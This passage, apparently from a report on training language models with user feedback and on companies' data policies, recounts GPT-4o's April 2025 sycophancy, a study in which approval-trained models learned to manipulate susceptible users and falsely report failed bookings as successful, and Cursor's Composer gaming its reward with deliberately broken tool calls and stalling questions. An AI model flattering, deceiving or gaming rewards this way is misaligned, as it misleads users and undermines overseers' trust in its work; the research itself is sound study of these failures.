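This is 67% for the factual answer and 79% for the chat reply. ImplicitRM counts each uncopied answer as partly good and partly bad, in these proportions.

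On three datasets, ImplicitRM's correction raised the share of variation in preferences that the reward model explained from 12% to 31%, from 15% to 52% and from 55% to 79%. The best older corrections reached 28%, 48% and 75%. However, Wang, Yang and colleagues started from datasets with known ratings and simulated the copying themselves. In a real log, a 4% copy rate could mean that 80% of users like the answer and 5% of those copy it, or that 5% like it and 80% of those copy it. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that it has estimated these chances correctly. To check the estimates, a company might need other evidence, such as a short survey of users who copied nothing.

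### Hearts as a reward

A heart is a deliberate judgment and therefore explicit feedback, although Han and colleagues call it implicit. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters to earn more hearts, in three steps:

1. They checked that hearts had something to do with lasting satisfaction. When the share of messages to which new users gave hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.
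2. They trained a reward model on a million examples, including 100,000 messages with hearts. One heart on one message is not a comparison, so this model predicts the probability that a message will receive a heart.
3. They combined its score with scores from two reward models trained on paid annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

The researchers then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version. In all three, the weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

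| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised hearts from 10 to about 13 per 10,000 messages. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages that contained "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye. When training put the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes did so at every turn, even when the user had not finished. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

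The helpfulness score came from a model of annotators' choices, so it may have fallen partly because users and annotators want different things. The repeated goodbyes are harder to justify this way. The heart model also distinguished poorly between true and false answers, and it gave lower scores to justified refusals.

It did forecast hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them. Han and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to decide which models to release, but only together with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

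### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had trouble training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

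By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favor agreeable responses.

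Giving more weight to users' thumbs ratings can make a flattering reply outscore an honest one, even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores the honest reply 1 point higher and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal 10%, the honest reply comes out ahead by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering reply comes out ahead by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

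OpenAI has not published its actual weights or results from training the same model without the thumbs signal. It called its explanation an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part" when combined with the others. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The episode is good evidence that adding user approval to the reward can be risky, but it doesn't show that the thumbs data alone caused the problem.

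OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, it compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new model with those of other users, and those with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

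The A/B test was a weak check on this particular update because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers and patterns of use. A model trained to win approval would likely do well on these measures.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. After a fuller review, it promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. Long-term satisfaction may be a better target than clicks, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that flatters them.

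### Models that learn which users to manipulate

Anyone who used the April update could notice the flattery, but bad behavior that only a few users see would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether training on user approval could produce such behavior.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds on conversations with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers. The training method, KTO, learns from single completions marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. The model behaved well at first in almost all the situations, but within a few rounds it had learned to win approval in harmful ways:

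- In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- As a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed with users' views, however extreme.

In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training for approval rewards this behaviour because, if the other users dislike such encouragement, a model that can tell the two groups apart pleases more people than one that treats everyone the same.

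In the main version, the descriptions implied that the susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held without this hint. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original.

Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, improved scores on the standard tests but barely changed the harmful behavior. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about success and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking if they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

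All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to approve of harmful answers. The researchers concede that the setup for harmful advice was unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do if such users exist and the model can recognize them, but not how many such users there are.

Paid raters are harder to target than users because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues note that raters who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's did, are an exception because they may reveal something about themselves.

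### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena submit a prompt, then vote for one of two unnamed models' answers or declare a tie. Each vote directly compares two answers, so the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model. But voters have no guidelines, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters' preference for answers that agreed with the user was strongest when the user's claim was invalid.

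The votes determine a prominent public ranking, and AI companies can also learn from the prompts and votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few companies received far more than their share of this data. It estimates each provider's share from how often its models appeared in combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers.

| Provider | Estimated share of Arena data |
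|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models combined | 29.7% |

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies could test many models privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants in the lead-up to Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, chance would give some higher scores than others. If the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average.

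Singh and colleagues trained models with different proportions of Chatbot Arena data to test whether the data itself gives an advantage. Raising its share from 0% to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. The ArenaHard prompts come from Chatbot Arena, so this is strong evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't show an equal benefit for other uses, such as a company's customer service.

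This account comes from one side of the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release. They want the organizers to limit the number of private variants and publish every score.

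### Cursor Tab

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, gets implicit feedback from programmers' ordinary work. Its Tab model predicts and suggests their next edit, which they can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Sometimes a programmer's next step can't be predicted, and a wrong suggestion is distracting. GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, addressed this with a separately trained filter that hid suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to show nothing when a suggestion was likely to be wrong.

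Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.15, so Tab should show it. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so Tab should not show it. To move the threshold to 40%, Cursor would change the rewards to 0.60 for an accepted suggestion and −0.40 for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

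Training on these rewards requires on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and accept about 30, and the number they didn't accept would fall from 70 to 49. These results would be expected if Tab had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

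Cursor gets a label for every suggestion it shows, which avoids much of the selection bias in thumbs-up clicks. But programmers may accept code and later discover that it is wrong.

### Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, but a simulated user is less realistic than a simulated computer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains on real sessions:

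1. Users work with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Software turns what the users did into rewards.
3. Engineers use the rewards to update the model.
4. They run the new checkpoint on a set of tests to make sure that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If it passes, they release it and start again.

A cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no baseline values or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much users gained.

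Composer also learned two ways to get a higher reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so when Composer was likely to fail at a task, it could avoid the penalty by deliberately making a broken call. If failure gives a reward of −1 and success gives 1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so having the example discarded is better. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Tab can similarly avoid a penalty by making no suggestion, which gives a reward of 0, but Cursor intended that.

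The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and the rate of editing would have fallen sharply without a correction. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

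Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to get something done will complain. That is plausible for a coding agent that avoids work, but less reassuring when users like the behavior, as with GPT-4o's flattery, because few of them will report it.

### Learning from follow-up messages

Chatbot users often complain about a response or correct it in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. It labeled 26.5% of them as repeats of an earlier request with some feedback added, and only 1.25% as praise. Wang, Li and colleagues used data in which about 12% of conversations were labeled as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction.

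#### Rewriting the answer

A complaint can show what a better answer would look like. In one version of Jin and colleagues' method, RLHI, a model rewrites its answer using the user's follow-up message, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The model also gets a short description of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. A second version uses this description without the follow-up message. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model picks the best and worst for that user.

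An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers. The untrained Llama model won 32.5% of the time, and the model trained on rewrites won 52.0%. When the model rewrote its answers without the feedback, the win rate was 46.3%. Rewriting alone therefore accounted for 13.8 points of the 19.5-point improvement, and users' feedback added the other 5.7.

Filtering also had a large effect. The first version of RLHI gained 23.4 points when Jin and colleagues used a reward model to help remove poor prompts and rewrites, but only 2.5 without the filter. In a separate test on reasoning, feedback raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%, but it came from simulated users, who pointed out mistakes in mathematical solutions that people had already checked step by step.

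#### Using dissatisfaction alone

Users rarely praise answers, so Wang, Li and colleagues designed DRIFT to work mostly without praise. DRIFT uses the answer that disappointed the user as the rejected completion. The current model generates the chosen completion from the whole conversation, including the complaint. After a round of DPO, the improved model generates new answers for the next round.

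DRIFT raised the score on WildBench, a test built from difficult user requests, from 48.7 to 51.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 58.4 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Another method, which used answers that had satisfied users as the chosen completions, lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9. DRIFT's weakness is that it does not check whether the new answer is better, but assumes the model can fix the problem once the user has pointed it out.

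### Is user feedback too noisy?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more doubtful in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They first found that feedback is hard to detect automatically. Two people who labeled the same conversations agreed well on whether a message contained feedback (kappa 0.70). GPT-4o-mini, using the researchers' improved instructions, found only 36% of the feedback that people identified, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

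Praise was also a poor sign of quality. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many came from people trying to get around the model's safety training, who thanked it when it complied. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore reward some that the model should have refused to give.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, one using the complaint and the other from scratch. They trained two older 7-billion-parameter models on each set. The table gives the results for WildChat conversations.

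| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Access to the user's complaint improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants. A model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

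#### A challenge to the judges

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback looks useless partly because AI judges fail to detect what it fixes. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the feedback. Some answers came from real conversations, and others contained an error they had planted, such as a database command with its condition deleted so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones.

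| Faulty answers | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then looked at cases in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. For real conversations, an AI judge that compared the two revisions preferred the one that fixed the problem 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

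The evidence from planted errors is stronger than that from real conversations. Human checkers agreed well with the automatic measure of whether a revision had fixed the problem when the error was planted (kappa 0.81), but much less on real conversations (kappa 0.24). The measure also depends on whether the revision addressed the user's feedback, which clearly favours a model that has seen the feedback.

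Both sides could be partly right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that feedback can help a model correct its current answer. Liu and colleagues asked whether training on such corrections makes a model better at new requests, which is harder to achieve. Their judge was GPT-4, which may have missed some improvements. The same doubt applies to the gains reported for RLHI and DRIFT, because those scores also came mostly from AI judges.

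#### Corrections and personal wishes

Some of the apparent noise is feedback that applies only to the user who gave it. For example, a user may ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan. The first recipe was not wrong, and a model that learned from the complaint to make every recipe vegan would serve most people worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

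One message can contain several kinds of feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a method called SLIFT that separates them before training. Suppose a user writes that a date is wrong, asks for a comparison with cooking and then requests a poem about something else. The correction would change the model's default behavior, a separate component would learn when a comparison might be welcome, and the model would learn nothing from the request for a poem. SLIFT requires a model to sort the feedback correctly, and GPT-4o-mini often failed even to detect feedback.

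### Mouse and eye movements

Chatbots could also collect feedback from the mouse movements and gaze of people who don't click on anything or complain. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 Mechanical Turk workers for *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, and used the workers' webcams to estimate where they were looking. The workers chatted with language models about topics they had picked and, in 695 comparisons, chose between two answers shown side by side.

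A reward model given only the text predicted people's choices between answers 55% of the time, little better than guessing. One that used mouse and eye movements was right 64% of the time. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Accuracy was 63% without the eye data and 61% without the mouse data, so the mouse was more useful than the webcam. With long answers, people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll, which showed what they were reading.

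The 64% figure is probably too high, because the researchers used all their data to select the 50 most useful features before testing the model on parts of the same data. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. Some features also cover the time when workers were entering their choices, so mouse position may partly reveal a choice they had already made. Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, so their movements would not show which of two they preferred.

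Chang and colleagues nevertheless found that training on the mouse-based predictions improved eight small language models by 0.35 points on a 10-point scale, compared with 0.12 for text-based predictions. The workers had consented to the recording, but the researchers warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without asking.

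## What the terms of API and consumer products permit

An AI company may have permission to store a conversation, to let staff or contractors read it, to train on it, or to share it with others. It can have one of these permissions without the rest, but people often ask about all four at once when they ask whether a company "uses" their data.

Suppose a bank pays for access to Google's Gemini models and builds a customer-service chatbot on them. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google logs the customers' questions and the model's answers for a limited time. It may use this log only to detect and prevent prohibited uses and to make legally required disclosures. If someone tries to plan a fraud with the chatbot, Google can investigate the conversation but can't use it to improve Gemini.

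Permission to read chats is also separate from permission to train on them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers the consumer chatbot, allows human reviewers to see chats for safety reasons even if the user has turned off training.

Sharing can mean giving a conversation to a contractor, a related company or the public. DeepSeek's privacy policy (2026) lets other companies in its group process users' personal data for several purposes, including model training. Users can also publish a chat by creating a link to it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI let search engines index such chats until the public objected, and that Amazon did the same with the user's name removed.

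### OpenAI's API rule before and after March 2023

Until March 1, 2023, OpenAI could by default train on data that customers sent through its API. From that day, according to TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, it would use API data for "service improvements", including training, only if the customer opted in. It also introduced a 30-day retention policy, with stricter options for some customers.

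Developers had complained that the old policy put privacy at risk and let OpenAI profit from their data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told TechCrunch that the company wanted to be "super friendly to developers". It also had a commercial reason to reassure businesses considering building on its models. Brockman said that API customers had always owned their inputs and outputs, but a customer could own a prompt and still have given OpenAI permission to train on it.

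The old rule shows only what OpenAI was allowed to do. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used prompts from the Playground and left out production API traffic.

### What API customers can share now

OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes three settings, all off by default. The owner of an organization's account can turn each one on for the whole organization or for selected projects.

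- **Playground feedback.** A thumbs-down button appears next to the model's responses in the Playground. A user who clicks it can send OpenAI a comment together with the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files. The page mentions no thumbs-up button, so this setting seems to collect only complaints.
- **Evaluation and fine-tuning data.** Customers can share the data they use to test OpenAI's models or train their own versions. In return, OpenAI runs up to seven evaluations a week for free. It also charges less for using models that come out of shared reinforcement fine-tuning jobs. Such data may be especially useful to OpenAI because it can include a customer's own standard for a good answer.
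- **Inputs and outputs.** OpenAI receives all the prompts and completions from the selected projects.

Some organizations that share their inputs and outputs get free tokens. The limit is 1 million tokens a day for a group of larger models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and 10 million for a group of smaller ones, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. Organizations in the two lowest usage tiers get a quarter of these amounts. Prompts and completions both count toward the limit, which resets at midnight UTC.

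If a request would exceed the limit on free tokens, OpenAI charges for the whole request. A customer who has used 975,000 of the million free tokens and then sends a request that uses 30,000 pays for all 30,000.

OpenAI started the offer in December 2024 and planned to end it on April 30, 2025, but announced an extension in *Good News! Extended*. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before ending the offer.

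The free tokens probably attract some customers more than others. If a million tokens would otherwise cost $5, an organization that used the full allowance for larger models every day would save about $1,800 a year, which could matter to a student or a new company but not to a large one. Enterprise customers and customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and completions OpenAI does not store, can't share their data this way. Other customers can choose to share only their least sensitive projects. The shared data is therefore unlikely to be a representative sample of API traffic.

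### Who gives the consent

The API customer gives consent, not the person who types the prompt. If a travel app's developer turns on sharing, travelers' questions go to OpenAI, even though the travelers have never seen the setting and may not know the app uses an OpenAI model.

OpenAI requires customers to confirm that they have the necessary permissions, and asks them not to share sensitive, confidential or proprietary information. DeepSeek's API terms (2025) are more explicit about end users. Developers must tell end users how they handle personal information, and must have users' consent or another legal basis for processing it and passing it to DeepSeek. Neither company describes checking that developers meet these requirements.

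Employers can also decide for their staff whether to share data for training. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a program in which organizations let Anthropic use their sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, for purposes that include training. An administrator enrolls the whole organization, and members are told but do not choose individually. The program covers only Claude Code sessions that run through Anthropic's own API, not the Claude apps or other API calls.

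Anthropic stores the shared sessions for up to two years, even if the organization leaves the program. It offered a discount on tokens until July 31, 2025, but the current description of the program mentions no payment.

### Current terms compared

The table shows the rules for training. The information comes from the companies' own pages, except for Meta, where it comes from King and colleagues, and Google's business product, where it comes from a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

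| Company | Consumer chatbot | Business product | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train unless the user opts out | No training unless the organization opts in | No training unless the organization opts in |
| Anthropic | May train if the user's training setting is on | No training by default | No training by default; optional program for Claude Code |
| Google | May train if "Keep activity" is on | No training in the enterprise version | Unpaid use: may train. Paid use: no training |
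| Meta | May train; no clear way to opt out | Not covered by the study | Not covered by the study |
| DeepSeek | May train unless the user opts out | No separate rule in its general terms | No promise not to train |

As of July 2025, Meta had released the weights of its leading models, so companies could run the models themselves without sending Meta their prompts.

#### Google's paid and unpaid API

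When developers use the limited free tier of the Gemini API or try the models on the Google AI Studio website, Google may use their prompts and the responses to improve its products and models. Human reviewers may read and annotate this data after Google disconnects it from the developer's account, API key and project.

An API request counts as paid only if it comes through a Google Cloud project with an active billing account. Use of AI Studio can count as paid even when it costs nothing, if the developer's account has access to such a project. If two developers entered the same prompt in AI Studio and only one had that access, Google could train on the other developer's prompt only.

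Google can train on what people submit for free in the United States, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, where it applies the data rules for paid services even to free use. Developers must also use the paid service for any app they offer to people in those countries.

Google and OpenAI both offer free use in exchange for data. OpenAI's customers have to turn sharing on, while developers outside Europe who use Google's free offer share their data by default.

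#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's general terms (2026) allow the company to use inputs and outputs "to a minimal extent" to improve its services and the technology behind them, after encrypting the data and removing identifying details. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone".

Under these terms, DeepSeek's services include its API. The separate API terms contain nothing about training, and they override the general terms only where the two conflict. The general permission therefore seems to cover API traffic, but it is unclear whether the switch also applies to it. The Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, also trains on user inputs by default.

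#### Anthropic's 2025 change

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had opted in or the chat had been flagged for breaking the company's rules. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on August 28, Anthropic announced that it would ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether it could train on their chats. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would choose in a pop-up window. The change took effect on October 8, ten days later than first planned, and after that date existing users had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

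Anthropic presented this change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now train on chats unless users disable the setting. Both descriptions are fair, since Anthropic asked every user, but someone who clicked through without changing anything would have agreed to training.

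The new terms apply to new chats and to old ones that a user resumes, so asking one more question in a chat from 2024 brings that chat under the new terms.

### What an opt-out does not cover

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. For example, if a user uploads and discusses blood test results, then asks for a low-salt recipe in the same conversation and gives it a thumbs-down, OpenAI may also train on the test results. One version of OpenAI's help page describes this exception, but another, dated March 13, 2026, does not mention it, so even a user who looked up the rules could have missed it.

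If a Gemini user sends feedback while the "Keep activity" setting is off, Google collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any files and data from connected apps in those chats. Trained reviewers examine the feedback and the accompanying chats.

Anthropic may also train on material that consumers send through its thumbs buttons. According to the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may train on business customers' chats and coding sessions too, when the customer sends feedback or reports a bug. An employee could therefore allow training on a session that the employer's contract would otherwise exclude.

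These exceptions make ratings easier to use as training data, because a user who clicks a rating gives the company both a label and permission to use the text it refers to.

According to the consumer version of *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out of model training. It may analyze them to detect violations of its rules and to train models for its Safeguards team. This suggests that these conversations would mainly train systems that recognize misuse, rather than Claude itself. But automated flags can be wrong, so a novelist's questions about poison, for example, might end up in this data.

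Opting out usually doesn't withdraw past conversations. At OpenAI, for example, it applies only to new ones. Deleting a chat may do more, as Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations for future training. Neither step changes a model that has already been trained on the data.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for training on a user's full coding environment, and changing the setting in ChatGPT does not affect it. Gemini's settings do not stop Google from anonymizing chats and using the resulting data to improve its services. OpenAI and Google both offer temporary chats that they do not train on.

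### How long companies keep the data

How long a company keeps a conversation can depend on whether the company may train on it, whether someone has reviewed it and whether it looks suspicious. The table's figures for Fable 5 and flagged content come from *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, an education company.

| Data | Retention |
|---|---|
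| Gemini chats with "Keep activity" off | 72 hours |
| Claude consumer chats, training not allowed | 30 days |
| Business conversations with Claude Fable 5 | 30 days under a June 2026 rule, later relaxed for some customers |
| Gemini chats with "Keep activity" on | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Claude Code sessions in the Development Partner Program | Up to two years |
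| Content that Anthropic has flagged | Up to two years |
| Gemini chats seen by reviewers | Up to three years, even if the user deletes them |
| Claude consumer chats, training allowed | Five years |
| DeepSeek users' input | As long as the account exists |

A longer retention period gives a company more chances to train on a chat. Anthropic could train several generations of models on a chat that it keeps for five years, but if it deletes a chat after 30 days, it can only use it in training during that time.

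Companies also keep data they don't intend to train on. Some cyberattacks become visible only across many requests, as when an attacker rewords a forbidden question hundreds of times until one version works. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its June 2026 rule that businesses using Fable 5 must let it keep their conversations for 30 days, even if their contracts promised zero data retention.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models, would not run its verified tests on the model because it did not want to expose its private questions. Anthropic later announced a system in which customers would store the data themselves. Until that system was ready, Anthropic let eligible enterprise customers use the model without data retention.

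These customers objected even though Anthropic does not train on commercial data by default. They had good reason to care about storage, since attackers can steal stored data and courts can demand it. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data.

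### What six companies' policies allow

King and colleagues at Stanford examined the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy, followed its links to more specific ones, and opened an account with each chatbot to find documents that appear only there. They studied the resulting 28 documents mostly as they stood in May 2025.

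The researchers sorted the contents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, which all six companies must follow. A second researcher reviewed each person's work. They considered language models too unreliable to use for the analysis.

They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, once Anthropic's change took effect. Businesses typically got the opposite default, which the researchers call a "two-tiered system". They also found that:

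- four of the companies appeared to include children's chats in training data
- only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training
- Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely
- important details were often missing from the main privacy policy, and the researchers had to read six documents to understand OpenAI's practices

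The evidence is stronger for some of the six companies than for others. Amazon's privacy policy does not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. The study is also inconsistent in places. For example, its text groups Google with Meta as having no clear way to opt out, but its table lists Google as having one. Google's current notice describes an opt-out setting.

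A bigger limitation is that the documents show what companies are allowed to do with chats, not what they do. King and colleagues argue that a company is training on the data unless it rules out that use. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, a summary of the study, likewise reports as a finding that the companies feed users' inputs back into their models. Privacy policies alone can't establish that, because a company may reserve broad rights that it barely uses.

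The defaults do not seem to have changed much since. Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (September 2026) that most major chatbots still used consumer conversations for training by default.

### The case for using conversations

The companies argue that training on real conversations makes their products better for everyone. OpenAI says this training makes models more accurate, more capable and safer. Microsoft argues that a wider variety of conversations helps its models understand regional languages and cultural references. Anthropic expects the data to improve Claude's coding and reasoning, and to make its safety systems less likely to flag harmless conversations. Google gives the example of learning which model best suits a particular question.

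These benefits are plausible, since real prompts differ from invented ones. King and colleagues mainly object to how companies obtain permission. Most people never change a default setting, and few know what they are agreeing to. The researchers think that OpenAI's phrase "Improve the model for everyone" plays on users' guilt, and they note that companies advertise the benefits without explaining the risks. They want the law to require an opt-in and companies to filter personal information out of chats by default.

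An opt-in would probably still give a large company plenty of data. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, so if 1% had agreed, OpenAI could have trained on conversations from 7 million people. The harder problem is that volunteers differ from other users. People who ask about an illness or a debt may be the least willing to share their chats, so models might improve least at answering those questions. Companies could reduce this difference by asking everyone directly, as Anthropic did, or by offering something in return, as OpenAI does with its free tokens.

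The argument for training on real conversations also applies to business data, because a law firm's prompts could teach a model a great deal about legal work. Yet AI companies generally don't train on this data unless the customer agrees, most likely because businesses read contracts and can switch providers, while most consumers accept the default.

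## How much usage data is actually trained on

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (the developer of Grok) have disclosed that they train on data from their users. Their official summaries don't give an amount.

A complete answer would state which logs were used, at what stage of training, in what quantity, and with what effect on the model. For example, a company might report that chats from free accounts supplied 2 million of its 5 million prompts for reinforcement learning, and that the model scored three points lower on a writing test when trained without them. The InstructGPT paper reports the first three but not the effect.

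Some of the evidence is disclosed by the company itself. Some is reported by journalists or researchers who saw documents or talked to insiders. The rest is inferred from other facts, such as a company's terms.

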